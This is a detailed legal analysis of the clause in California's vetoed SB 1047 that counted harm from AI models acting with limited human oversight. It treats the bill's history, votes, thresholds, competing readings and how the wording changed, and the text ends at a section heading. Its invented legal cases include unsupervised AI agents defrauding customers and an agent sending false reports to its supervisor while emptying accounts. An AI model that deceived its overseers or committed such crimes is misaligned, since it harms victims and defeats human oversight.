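# California SB 1047's harm clause for AI models acting with limited human oversight

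## The bill and its four kinds of critical harm

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill on the safety of very large AI models. Its formal name was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. "Frontier" was the industry's word for the most capable models of the day. The bill would have required companies that train such models to test them for a short list of catastrophic harms and take precautions against them. It would also have barred companies from releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. The Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, so it never took effect.

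The bill called these catastrophes "critical harm" and defined four kinds. The limited-oversight clause covered one of them, harm from an AI model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

### Author, sponsors and votes

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and Senators Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern signed on as coauthors. Wiener had already outlined the same idea in SB 294, the Safety in Artificial Intelligence Act. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, that framework would have required AI labs to test their most advanced models for safety risks and tell the state how they planned to respond to any they found. SB 1047 added numbers, deadlines and penalties to the outline.

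In Sacramento, a bill's "sponsor" is usually an outside group that helps to draft the bill and campaigns for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. The first was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which KQED called the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The second was Encode Justice, a youth organisation that works on AI policy. The third, Economic Security California Action, had a different focus. Its director, Teri Olle, discussed the few companies that dominate the AI market and CalCompute, a public computing cluster that the bill would also have initiated, in the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*.

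The dates and votes below come from the legislative history on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
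| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate concurs in the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 |
| 9 September | The bill goes to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it | |

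The two Senate votes were on different texts. The bill went through ten amended versions, five of them after the 32–1 vote in May, and the limited-oversight clause was among the parts that changed. Only the floor votes of 28 and 29 August were on the final wording. By then the number of senators opposed had grown from one to nine, although the later amendments mostly addressed industry objections.

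Reports from those two days give different vote counts. For the Assembly, the Los Angeles Times, in *AI safety bill passes California Legislature*, reported 41–9, Bloomberg Law, in *AI Public Safety Risk Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2024), reported 41–7, and CalMatters (2024) reported 48–15. The official roll call, in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024), lists 48 ayes and 16 noes by name. Reporters most likely took the lower counts before every member's vote was in. Wiener's own press release similarly gave the Senate's concurrence vote as 29–9, one aye short of the official 30–9.

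Overriding a governor's veto in California takes a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. In August, the bill had reached that threshold in the Senate but fallen six votes short in the Assembly, where 15 members did not vote. The Legislature did not override the veto.

Positions on the bill did not follow party lines. Devon Mathis, a Republican from Visalia, spoke for it on the Assembly floor, while Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto it. The Los Angeles Times counted Elon Musk and the AI company Anthropic among the supporters and Meta and OpenAI among the opponents, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stopped short of an endorsement, writing to Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. All of these positions were on the bill as a whole, and they do not show what these people and companies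 thought of the limited-oversight clause.

### Which models and which companies

The bill's duties attached to a "covered model". The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), gave two ways for a model to become one:

- Its developer trained it with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), at a computing cost above $100 million.
- Its developer made it by fine-tuning a covered model, that is, by adjusting the trained model with additional data, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

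In either case, the model had to pass both the operations test and the cost test. The developer calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a company that owned its chips would still have used the rental price.

The bill originally had no cost test. In April, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), it covered a model that passed 10^26 operations or that its developer could reasonably expect to perform about as well as one that did. The final text has no performance test. Brookings, in *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), explains the dollar figure as a response to falling computing prices, since a bill with only an operations limit would eventually have reached small companies. Under the cost test, however, a model trained for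 $60 million could be as capable as a covered one, and as able to do harm unsupervised, while its developer would have had no obligations under the bill's testing and release rules.

From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operations thresholds by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The dollar figures would have changed only with inflation unless the Legislature amended them.

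When Wiener introduced the bill, his office described the systems above the threshold as substantially more powerful than any that existed at the time. Four months later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for the June hearing, still described them as "not yet known to exist".

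A second term, "covered model derivative", extended the rules to copies of a covered model. It included unmodified copies, copies with changes other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. In the final text, this last category covered a copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded copies fine-tuned for a few thousand dollars, although these would be by far the most common. The June version had no dollar figure in this category, so the cost condition looks like a drafting slip from a late amendment. A court might well have declined to read it literally.

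A "developer" was a person who initially trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the limits. The bill defined "person" to cover individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, which excluded government agencies. A business that only used a covered model or built a product on one had no duties as a developer.

Opponents often described the bill's reach differently. Brookings collected several examples: the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of training costs, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs". Brookings has the stronger case on who carried the duties, because the final text clearly gave a small company none unless it spent on the scale of a very large one. Li's worry makes more sense as one about indirect effects, since a startup that depends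 on free, downloadable models would suffer if large developers stopped releasing them.

### The four harms

Each kind of critical harm had to be one that a covered model or a derivative "caused or materially enabled". The bill left "materially enable" undefined. In ordinary usage it means contributing to a harm in a way that matters without being its direct cause, as a model would if it supplied a missing step in the design of a weapon. The California Legislature listed these four:

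- **Weapons:** the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- **Cyberattacks:** mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it.
- **The limited-oversight clause:** mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and whose conduct would, "if committed by a human, constitute a crime" of certain kinds.
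- **Other grave harms:** threats to public safety and security of comparable severity to the rest of the list.

The clause covered only very large harms. A model that emptied a few hundred bank accounts on its own would have fallen far short of the clause's threshold, however criminal the act, and the case would have been left to existing law, which the bill expressly kept in place. The weapons item required mass casualties and had no dollar alternative. The $500 million figure, like the thresholds for covered models, would have risen with inflation from 2026.

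Most short descriptions of the bill at the time left out the limited-oversight clause. In the bill's findings, the Legislature warned of AI that is not "properly subject to human controls", but the dangers it named were weapons of mass destruction and weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities. Senator Scott Wiener's February announcement mentioned critical infrastructure, biological weapons and cyberattacks. Brookings summarised the bill by the weapons and cyberattack items, and the Los Angeles Times by cyberattacks alone. After the final vote, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the senator's office, came closest to describing the clause in popular terms when it spoke of protecting society from AI being used to "unleash automated crime". That phrase still suggests that a person unleashes the crime, which the clause did not require.

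The June analysis for the Assembly privacy committee is an exception. It begins with an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned, among other things, of losing control of autonomous AI systems, and it presents the bill as a framework for oversight in response to that danger. Its summary also lists the clause separately, as it was then worded. So at least one committee had a description of this kind of harm before it. But much of the public argument over SB 1047 was about other things, so a statement for or against the bill is weak evidence of a view on this clause.

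### What the definition did, and two legal terms

SB 1047's definition of critical harm had effect only through the provisions that used the term, which were mostly duties on developers. It determined which risks developers had to test for and guard against, and which risks, if they remained unreasonable, barred them from using or releasing a model. It also determined what incident reports and some whistleblower protections covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stressed that the bill created no licensing regime and did not ban AI above a given amount of computing power. That is a fair account of the text, since the closest provision to a ban, the bar on release, depended on the risk a particular model posed.

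The clause used criminal law to determine which of the grave things a model might do counted as critical harm. It did not create a crime, so nobody could have prosecuted a model under it or convicted a developer for what the model did. The state's Attorney General was responsible for enforcement and could bring a civil lawsuit against a developer that breached its own duties.

That standard brought in the idea of a **mental state**. Most serious crimes require an act by a person who intended the result, knowingly risked it, or was extremely careless. A road death can be murder, a lesser homicide, or no crime, depending on which of these, if any, a prosecutor can prove. The limited-oversight clause counted only crimes that require intent, recklessness, or gross negligence. That test is awkward to apply to software, so the clause treated the model's conduct as if a human had committed it.

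**Reasonable care**, which the bill required of developers, is a standard from negligence law. It means the care that a reasonable person would take in the same situation. California already imposes a general duty of this kind. Under section 1714 of its Civil Code, which the Senate Judiciary Committee cited as existing law, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". Brookings argued that the bill therefore mostly spelled out, for one industry, a standard that already bound it and that courts had applied for centuries.

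In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court was to consider four factors: the quality of the developer's written safety plan, how faithfully it had followed the plan, how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated and managed the risk of critical harm. None of these was conclusive. A company could cite lax competitors in its defence as easily as the Attorney General could cite careful ones against it. Because the standard concerned conduct, a developer that had taken every sensible precaution could have met it even if its model went on to cause a disaster.

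## What the clause counted as a critical harm

The limited-oversight clause set four conditions for a critical harm, based on the size of the harm, its link to a covered model, the degree of human oversight over the model that acted, and whether that model's conduct would be a crime if a human did it.

A harm that did not meet one of the clause's conditions could still count as another of the four kinds of critical harm. Three exclusions applied to all four.

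Because Newsom vetoed the bill, no court interpreted this wording. Where it is unclear, the best guides are the rest of the bill, the committee papers, and the rules judges usually use to read statutes.

### Size of the harm

The bill did not define "mass casualties". In ordinary English, casualties include the injured as well as the dead. Emergency planners use "mass casualty incident" for an event with more patients than local services can handle, which in a small town might mean a dozen. The $500 million alternative suggests a larger number, since the Legislature treated the two as equally serious. The threshold surely lay somewhere between two deaths and a hundred, but a developer could not have known where.

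The bill also left "damage" undefined, which made the clause's dollar threshold less exact than it looks. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis from July 2024, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), cites the 2010 "Flash Crash" as a warning about automated trading. The Dow Jones index fell about 1,000 points within minutes, erasing nearly $1 trillion of market value. That loss was about 2,000 times the clause's threshold. Most of it was reversed when prices recovered, although investors who sold at the bottom had lost real money to those who bought. The bill did not specify whether to measure damage before or after such a recovery, or whether to subtract money that victims later got back.

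The bill also did not explain how to add up small losses. The cyberattack item mentioned a "series of cyberattacks", while the limited-oversight clause said only "conduct", which in ordinary usage can include many repeated acts. Thefts totalling $500 million would usually consist of thousands of small ones, so it makes sense to add them together when they belong to one scheme. The case is harder if a thousand businesses each run their own copy of the same model, and each copy separately steals $500,000. Under the bill, each copy was a separate covered model derivative, which suggests a thousand separate actors, none of them near the threshold. But if a single flaw in the original model caused all the thefts, it would be strange to ignore the total, because the developer's tests should have found that flaw.

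### The covered model and the model that acts

A covered model that does the harm itself has plainly "caused" it. The words "materially enabled" matter when the model contributes indirectly. In *Guide to SB 1047*, which goes through the bill's near-final text line by line, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz held that the model's contribution had to make a real difference to the outcome. He thought courts would probably have required this even without the word "materially". His reading is sensible, though it is only one supporter's view of the bill.

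The clause requires a link to a covered model, but it attributes the harmful conduct to "an artificial intelligence model", without the word "covered". The model that acts could therefore be a different one. Suppose an engineer uses a covered model to design and train a small model for $2 million, and the small model later commits fraud with nobody watching. The covered model materially enabled the fraud by building the small model, which is enough under the clause's wording.

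Two other parts of the bill that the California Legislature passed support this reading. The bill required developers to explain how their testing dealt with the possibility that someone could use a covered model to create another covered model in a harmful way, so the drafters had considered models that build models. It also protected employees who warned that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "including a model that is not a covered model". Every critical harm had to involve a covered model, so this protection makes most sense if an uncovered model could do the damage with a covered model involved earlier in the chain of events. The drafters of the whistleblower section may, however, have overlooked the definition of critical harm.

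If the two models are different, the oversight condition applies to the one that acts. If the covered model builds a smaller one that then runs unwatched, the condition is met even if an engineer checked every step of the build.

### What "limited" oversight meant

The bill defined "fine-tuning", "model weight" and "person", but not "limited". Courts could have given the word at least three meanings. On a narrow reading, oversight is limited only when nobody has effective control of the model. On a middle reading, it is limited when people are involved but could not realistically notice and stop the harmful acts. On a wide reading, it is limited whenever people do not approve every significant step. The table applies each reading to some common arrangements.

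| Arrangement | Narrow: no effective control | Middle: too little to catch the harm | Wide: less than step-by-step approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs on a server its owner does not know about | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| It works overnight and the owner reads a log in the morning | Arguable | Limited, if the harm is done by morning | Limited |
| A person approves payments above $10,000, and the model makes many smaller ones | Not limited | Limited, if the small payments do the harm | Limited |
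| A person approves every action without reading it | Arguable | Limited | Arguable |
| A person reads and approves every action | Not limited | Not limited | Not limited |

Some descriptions of the clause lend the narrow reading some support. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned summary by supporters of the bill, paraphrases the clause as covering a model that "autonomously engages" in criminal conduct, and thezvi also summarized it as harm done autonomously. Earlier drafts used the word "autonomously". According to the analysis on CalMatters, the Assembly Judiciary Committee described the July amendments to the definition of critical harm as clarifying, and a clarification should not have widened the clause very much.

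Still, "limited" oversight implies some oversight. Courts also tend to assume that legislators who change a word mean to change its effect. California's later law on frontier models uses the phrase "no meaningful human oversight", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. That phrase shows that a narrower wording was easy to write.

The wide reading, by contrast, would treat any oversight short of approving every step as limited. Almost all automation would then meet the condition, since people automate work so that they do not have to approve every step. Courts usually avoid readings that leave a statute's words with so little effect.

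The middle reading is the most convincing, because it gives the condition some effect and fits the concern in the bill's findings about AI that is not properly under human control. Its weakness is that once a disaster has happened, whatever oversight existed has failed, so it is easy to conclude that it was too limited. A developer would have had to make the same judgement in advance, about customers it had never met. On this point, Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* was right to call the definition of critical harm "ambiguous".

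The list "oversight, intervention, or supervision" adds another uncertainty, because a system can be subject to plenty of one and little of another. Oversight usually means general monitoring, supervision means closer direction of the work, and intervention means stepping in to change or stop it. An operator with ample oversight of a trading system might watch everything it does on a screen but have limited ability to intervene because they cannot halt it for ten minutes. Because the list uses "or", the more natural reading is that a serious shortage of any one of the three was enough.

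#### Ordinary automation and lost control

A model could meet the oversight condition without escaping anyone's control. An agent that a business deployed openly and within the developer's terms of use would meet it if nobody watched the agent closely. The bill also defined four kinds of AI safety incident, one of which involved a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". The limited-oversight clause had no such wording, so a model could meet its oversight condition while doing exactly what a user had asked.

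The clause therefore covered more than machines slipping out of human control. It excluded ordinary automation by requiring large-scale harm and conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. A warehouse system that reorders stock all night without supervision meets the oversight condition, but it does nothing that would be criminal.

A model that deceives its supervisors is closer to what people usually mean by losing control. Suppose an agent sends its supervisor false reports while it empties accounts. The supervisor is still assigned to monitor the agent and can still stop it. On the middle reading, oversight is limited anyway, because the supervisor cannot see the agent emptying the accounts. On the narrow reading, a developer could argue that the supervisor had effective control and failed to use it.

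The clause also referred only to "human" oversight and did not require the human to be honest or responsible, so a criminal who directed a model closely was overseeing it. If a model robbed people, the harm was therefore less likely to fall under this clause when a criminal directed it closely than when they gave the instruction and left it unsupervised, even if the losses were the same.

### The comparison with a human offender

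California's criminal law applies to persons, so the clause could apply it to software only by comparing the software's conduct with a human's. US federal law makes a similar comparison for children, defining juvenile delinquency as a violation of the law that would have been a crime if an adult had committed it.

The comparison to human crimes gave the bill a list of serious wrongs, such as murder, theft and arson, that courts had already spent generations defining. It also meant that nobody had to prove that a model has a mind or can deserve blame. The developer's duties depended on what kind of conduct to guard against, and a model's unsupervised theft of $600 million is just as harmful whether or not the model is conscious.

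But the comparison with children does not hold for mental state. A fifteen-year-old who takes a car has thoughts and intentions that a court can investigate, so the court only has to imagine that the child is older. With a model, someone also has to decide what the imagined human knew and intended, and the clause did not explain how to do that.

Suppose that an unsupervised agent deletes the records of a large hospital group. A court could approach the question in several ways.

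- **Infer it from behaviour.** Juries do this with human defendants, who seldom announce what they intend. If the agent first disabled the backups and then deleted the records, a human who did the same would look malicious. If it misread a date and deleted the wrong folder, a human would look careless or merely unlucky.
- **Look inside the model.** Lawyers could examine its written reasoning or internal workings for signs of a plan. This might produce better evidence, but it partly brings back the question of what goes on in a model's "mind", which the comparison had avoided.
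- **Assume it.** The court could give the imagined human whatever mental state the crime requires. The deletion would then count even if it was a pure accident, because a human who did it maliciously would be guilty.

The third approach has some support in the bill's history. In the version that went to the June committee hearing, the imagined human had "the requisite mental state", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). The final text omits those words and counts only crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence. That limit would exclude almost nothing if a court always assumed the necessary mental state, since nearly every way of killing people or destroying property is a crime when done on purpose. Inferring the mental state from the model's behaviour therefore fits the final wording best, with its written reasoning as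 additional evidence where it exists.

Hard cases remain, particularly for language models, which often state falsehoods without any sign of a plan to deceive. In law, a salesman who believes his false claim is not committing fraud. If a model tells a million customers something untrue, a court would have to decide whether the imagined human in its place was lying or mistaken, and how much that human knew. If a model trained on medical textbooks recommended a fatal combination of drugs, that could be an innocent mistake for an ordinary person but gross negligence for a pharmacist.

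### Crimes inside and outside the clause

The conduct had to result in death, great bodily injury, property damage or property loss. California's criminal law defines "great bodily injury" as a significant or substantial physical injury. Conduct that caused only other kinds of harm, such as a rigged election or a mass leak of private messages, did not meet this condition.

The crime also had to be one "specified in the Penal Code". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) summarized this as the California Penal Code, which is surely correct, because "Penal Code" is the name of a set of California statutes. The clause also covered soliciting or aiding and abetting such a crime. A model could therefore meet the condition by talking people into violence or helping another model steal, without carrying out the act itself.

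The importance of the clause's three mental states depended on the kind of harm. Under the Penal Code, gross negligence can be enough for involuntary manslaughter, so the clause could cover a model that caused many deaths through extreme carelessness. Destroying property through gross negligence is generally not a Penal Code crime, although recklessly starting a fire is. For purely financial harm, the clause therefore mostly covered conduct that looks deliberate.

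Several kinds of disaster fell outside this part of the definition:

- **Pure accidents.** If a human in the model's place would have had no criminal mental state, the conduct did not qualify.
- **Ordinary negligence.** The Penal Code does punish some of it. A driver can commit a form of vehicular manslaughter without gross negligence, for example. But the clause did not count crimes of that kind. If an unsupervised driving system killed a hundred people through everyday driving errors, it would have failed this condition.
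- **Crimes found only in other codes.** California puts the illegal dumping of hazardous waste in its Health and Safety Code and price-fixing between competitors in its Business and Professions Code. Neither is in the Penal Code, and nor are federal crimes.

The choice of code could matter a great deal for securities offences, because California's bans on market manipulation and on selling securities with false statements are in its Corporations Code rather than its Penal Code. An agent that cheated investors out of their money might still have met the condition, because lying to someone to get their money is also theft under the Penal Code. But an agent that placed thousands of fake orders to move a share price could cause enormous losses without taking money from anyone it had lied to directly. A prosecutor would have to read the law of theft more broadly than usual to cover that.

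The Flash Crash, the Assembly Judiciary Committee's example of financial danger, would probably not have met the clause's conditions. If the algorithms were only reacting to one another, there was no criminal mental state to infer. If someone had used them to manipulate the market, the obvious offence would have fallen outside the Penal Code. It is hard to see a principled reason for this gap. The Penal Code was a convenient list of serious crimes, but it omits some that automated systems are well suited to commit.

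### The three exclusions

The first exclusion covered harm from information a model supplied, if an ordinary person could reasonably get the same information from a source other than a covered model or derivative. It mattered more for weapons instructions than for a model acting by itself. Under the limited-oversight clause, it would mainly have applied when the model helped someone else, for example by passing on a lock-picking guide that anyone can find in a library.

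An earlier version of this exclusion would have weakened the clause much more by leaving out harms that would not have been "significantly more difficult to cause" without a covered model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that this could exempt a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because its creator could have stabbed people just as easily without it. The committee's amendment narrowed the exclusion to public information. The committee acknowledged that this version was also imperfect, partly because the information might itself have come from another advanced AI. To address this, the final text required a source other than a covered model or derivative, but it is still unclear whether a website that reprints a model's answers qualifies.

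Under the second exclusion, a harm did not count if a covered model was combined with another program but did not materially contribute to that program's ability to do harm. For example, a factory might use a covered model to write its weekly reports while a separate system controls the machines. If the machines killed people, the deaths would not be a critical harm just because the factory also used a covered model.

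The third exclusion removed harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* predicted that judges would treat this as a "but-for" test, asking whether the harm would have happened without the developer's activities. This would rarely have excluded harm that a model carried out itself, because the model could not have acted if the developer had not created it. The exclusion would have mattered when something else would have produced the same harm, such as a criminal with another equally capable model ready to use.

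The word "storage" matters because thieves could copy a model from a developer's servers and leave it running a fraud. The developer would not have released the model, but its storage of the model would have made the theft possible. The third exclusion did not mention carelessness, so a harm could be a critical harm even if the developer had been careful. The developer's care mattered when a court decided whether it had broken its duties. thezvi mixed up these two parts of the bill by writing that harms counted only if the developer had also failed to take reasonable care.

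### Overlaps with the other kinds of critical harm

One event could fit several items. If an unsupervised model released a biological weapon and killed thousands, both the weapons item and the limited-oversight clause would apply. The overlap made no practical difference, because all four kinds of harm triggered the same duties. The separate items mattered when an event met the conditions of only one.

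The cyberattack item did not require limited human oversight, or conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. It covered a model that carried out an attack, whether alone or under a hacker's close direction, and a model that only gave precise instructions for one. But the target had to be critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously harm security, health or safety "in the state". Suppose a model broke into a chain of clothing shops and destroyed $550 million of data. Clothing shops are unlikely to be critical infrastructure, so the cyberattack item would not apply. If the model had acted with little supervision, the limited-oversight clause could apply instead, since malicious hacking is a Penal Code crime. If a hacker had guided it throughout, neither item would apply. An attack on another state's power grid could similarly fall outside the cyberattack item if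 it had no serious effect in California, but the limited-oversight clause did not mention where the harm occurred.

The fourth item covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity and did not mention human oversight or crime. It could in principle have included many events that narrowly failed the limited-oversight clause. For example, 200 deaths from ordinary negligence are as severe a harm as 200 deaths from gross negligence, so they could qualify under the item's plain wording.

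There is a good argument against reading the fourth item so widely. If it covered every harm that was severe enough, the careful conditions in the other three items would be pointless. Courts also usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to those already on it. The most reasonable compromise depends on the words "public safety and security". A deadly failure of hospital systems obviously threatens public safety, while a very large consumer fraud does not, even though it may cost more. On that reading, the fourth item would have covered some harms that narrowly fell outside the other three and killed or endangered people, and few that only cost money. But a cautious developer could not have relied on that reading, and the item made the outer limit of the definition much less certain than it looks from the numbers.

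### Four invented cases

The following cases are invented. In each, the software is built on a covered model, so it counts as a covered model derivative.

- **Unsupervised fraud.** A company uses an AI agent to sell home-repair plans. Over eight months, the agent sells 310,000 plans at $2,000 each, for $620 million in total, by promising free roof replacements that the plans do not include. One employee reads one conversation in every thousand.
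- **Directed fraud.** The sales and losses are the same, but a manager writes the false promises and 30 employees read and approve the agent's messages before it sends them.
- **Software error.** An agent that manages stored data misreads a date format and deletes the records of 1,400 businesses overnight. Each loses $500,000, which makes $700 million altogether. Nobody is on duty.
- **One death.** A warehouse robot working without supervision repeatedly strikes an employee and kills him. It also does $4 million of damage.

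| Case | Size | Covered model | Limited oversight | Crime if a human did it | Within the clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised fraud | Yes, $620 million | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the falsehoods look deliberate | Probably |
| Directed fraud | Yes, $620 million | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Software error | Yes, $700 million | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One death | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

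None of the exclusions changes these results, because the false promises, the deletion and the attack were not publicly available information, the covered model was central to each system, and the developer had created and released the model.

The clause fits the unsupervised fraud best, but two of its conditions are still open to dispute. The first is limited human oversight, which was met on any but the narrowest reading, since the employee saw only about 310 of the 310,000 sales conversations. The second is whether a human who did the same thing would have committed a crime. The relevant crime is theft by false pretences, which requires a person to know that the promise is false and to intend to defraud. If the agent had the correct terms in its instructions and gave them accurately whenever a customer mentioned a lawyer, a human who behaved that way would look like a fraudster. But the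 clause would not cover the same losses if the agent garbled the terms at random, sometimes to the company's disadvantage, because a human who did that would look confused.

The amount is also open to dispute, because the customers did receive plans that covered other repairs. If each plan was worth $400, they received $124 million of value and their net loss was $496 million, just under the threshold. A developer would argue for the net figure and the Attorney General for the full $620 million, and the bill did not specify which to use.

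The directed fraud does not meet the limited-oversight condition because the employees check the agent's work. Each of the 30 employees handles about 43 of the roughly 1,300 daily sales. If the manager had worked alone, he could have read only a small part of the conversations. He would have designed the fraud and left the agent to carry it out, which counts as limited supervision on the middle reading. Hiring the employees therefore puts the harm outside the clause. The fourth item probably does not cover it either, because a fraud over roof repairs is hard to describe as a threat to public safety. The manager would still be guilty of theft under existing law, and victims could still sue the company.

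The software error causes the largest financial loss of the four and fails only the comparison with a human. Vandalism requires malice, and California's computer crime law requires a person to know that they are accessing the data and to lack permission for what they do to it. A night clerk who misread a date while doing an assigned job would not be guilty of either. The error would qualify if a court assumed whatever mental state the crime needed, which is a strong practical reason to reject that approach. It could also qualify if the records belonged to hospitals and 40 patients died. Gross negligence can be enough for manslaughter, so a court would have to consider how careless a human would have been to delete medical records without checking for a backup. Even if the carelessness was only ordinary, the 40 deaths might qualify under the fourth item.

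The robot's conduct looks like murder or manslaughter, but one death is not mass casualties, and $4 million is less than one per cent of the damage threshold. Existing law on wrongful death and defective products would deal with it. However, the clause required the conduct to result in a death or another listed injury and in $500 million of damage, and the damage did not have to consist of the injury itself. If the killing forced the warehouse company to shut down all its robots for a month at a cost of $600 million, both requirements would be met on a literal reading. A court might well decide that the shutdown was the company's own business decision and too remote from the robot's act to count.

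## How the wording changed between February and September 2024

The final wording of the limited-oversight clause dates from 3 July 2024, eight weeks before the Legislature passed the bill. Earlier that year the clause had at least three other wordings, which covered different harms. One left out almost all fraud, and another covered deaths only if they added up to $500 million of damage.

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve texts of SB 1047: the bill as Wiener introduced it, ten amended versions, and the enrolled text that went to the governor. The table covers the texts in which the clause or the definition around it changed.

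| Date of text | Wording in brief | Effect on scope |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | At least $500 million of damage by a model that "autonomously" does what would violate the Penal Code if a human did it | Starting point |
| 5 June at the latest | The imagined human has "the necessary mental state", and the conduct causes bodily harm, theft or harm to property | Wider for accidents, slightly narrower otherwise |
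| 20 June | Mass casualties now count as well as $500 million of damage, but the crime must be a "serious or violent felony" | Wider for deaths, much narrower for financial harm |
| 3 July | "Limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" replaces "autonomously", and crimes of intent, recklessness or gross negligence replace serious or violent felonies | Much wider for financial harm, narrower for accidents |
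| 19 August | The clause stays the same, but a model must now "materially" enable a harm, and a new exclusion covers harms that the developer's own activities did not bring about | Slightly narrower |

The clause did not change again on 22 August, when the Assembly last amended the bill, or in the enrolled text of 3 September.

### The clause as a "hazardous capability"

The clause was in the bill as introduced on 7 February. To fall within it, a model had to cause damage of $500 million or more by acting "autonomously" in a way that would violate the Penal Code if a human did the same. Any Penal Code crime qualified, however minor, if the damage reached that amount. The wording was unchanged in the 16 April text, so both Senate committees that voted on the bill in April considered this version.

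At that stage, the clause was one of four harms listed in the definition of a different term, "hazardous capability". A covered model had a hazardous capability if it could "be used to enable" one of these harms and the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The bill also used the term "critical harm", but only for harms on that list.

Under the early bill, a developer's requirements depended on what its model was able to do. The developer could avoid most of them by making a "positive safety determination", which meant it had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out. The April text renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

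That test suited the weapons item better than the limited-oversight clause. A developer can find out roughly what a model knows about nerve agents by questioning it. Crime is harder to rule out because it mostly draws on ordinary skills. An agent that can run an online shop for a month without help can probably also use one to defraud customers. Once models could do such work at scale, few developers could have excluded the possibility of $500 million in criminal damage.

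The phrase "used to enable" was also a poor fit, since it suggests that someone is using the model. A model that empties bank accounts on its own initiative is committing the theft itself. The February bill partly addressed this problem by telling developers not to start training if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. By June, however, the matching rule on releasing a model mentioned only "an individual". Read literally, the rule did not bar the release of a model that might commit crimes unprompted. This was an odd omission, given that the harm clause covered models that act by themselves, though developers' general duty to take other reasonably necessary measures might have filled the gap.

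The early limited-oversight clause also measured harm only in money, with a threshold of $500 million in damage. The cyberattack item did the same, while the weapons item already counted mass casualties. Nothing in the bill suggested that "damage" included the value of a life, though a court could perhaps have counted deaths at a dollar value. The US Department of Transportation uses roughly $13 million per death prevented when it assesses safety rules, and at that rate 39 deaths would have met the threshold. Mass killings were more likely to come under the fourth item, which then covered "other threats to public safety and security" of comparable severity.

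### A mental state for the imagined human

By 5 June the clause specified that the hypothetical human acted "with the necessary mental state", and it required the model's conduct to cause either "bodily harm to another human" or "the theft of, or harm to, property". Both requirements were added after 16 April, in one or more of the amendments of 30 April, 16 May and 5 June, so the Senate's 32–1 vote on 21 May may have been on either wording. "Another human" looks like a slip, since the model is not human.

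The February text left open whether a pure accident could count. A human who wiped a company's files would have violated the Penal Code if they did so maliciously, but not by accident. The later wording made the mental state part of the hypothetical in which a human commits the act, so a court could assume whatever intention the crime required.

The change most likely widened the clause, although a reader could easily mistake its reference to mental state for a new safeguard for developers. A defence lawyer might have argued that the model's behaviour had to show signs of the necessary mental state. That reading is possible, but the grammar makes it less likely.

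The required results narrowed the clause slightly by excluding crimes that cost people money without theft or harm to property. Such cases would have been rare. For example, if a model had bribed officials to cancel a rival's contract and caused $600 million in lost profits, a court could have doubted whether lost profits were harm to property.

### The June rewrite and the robot with a knife

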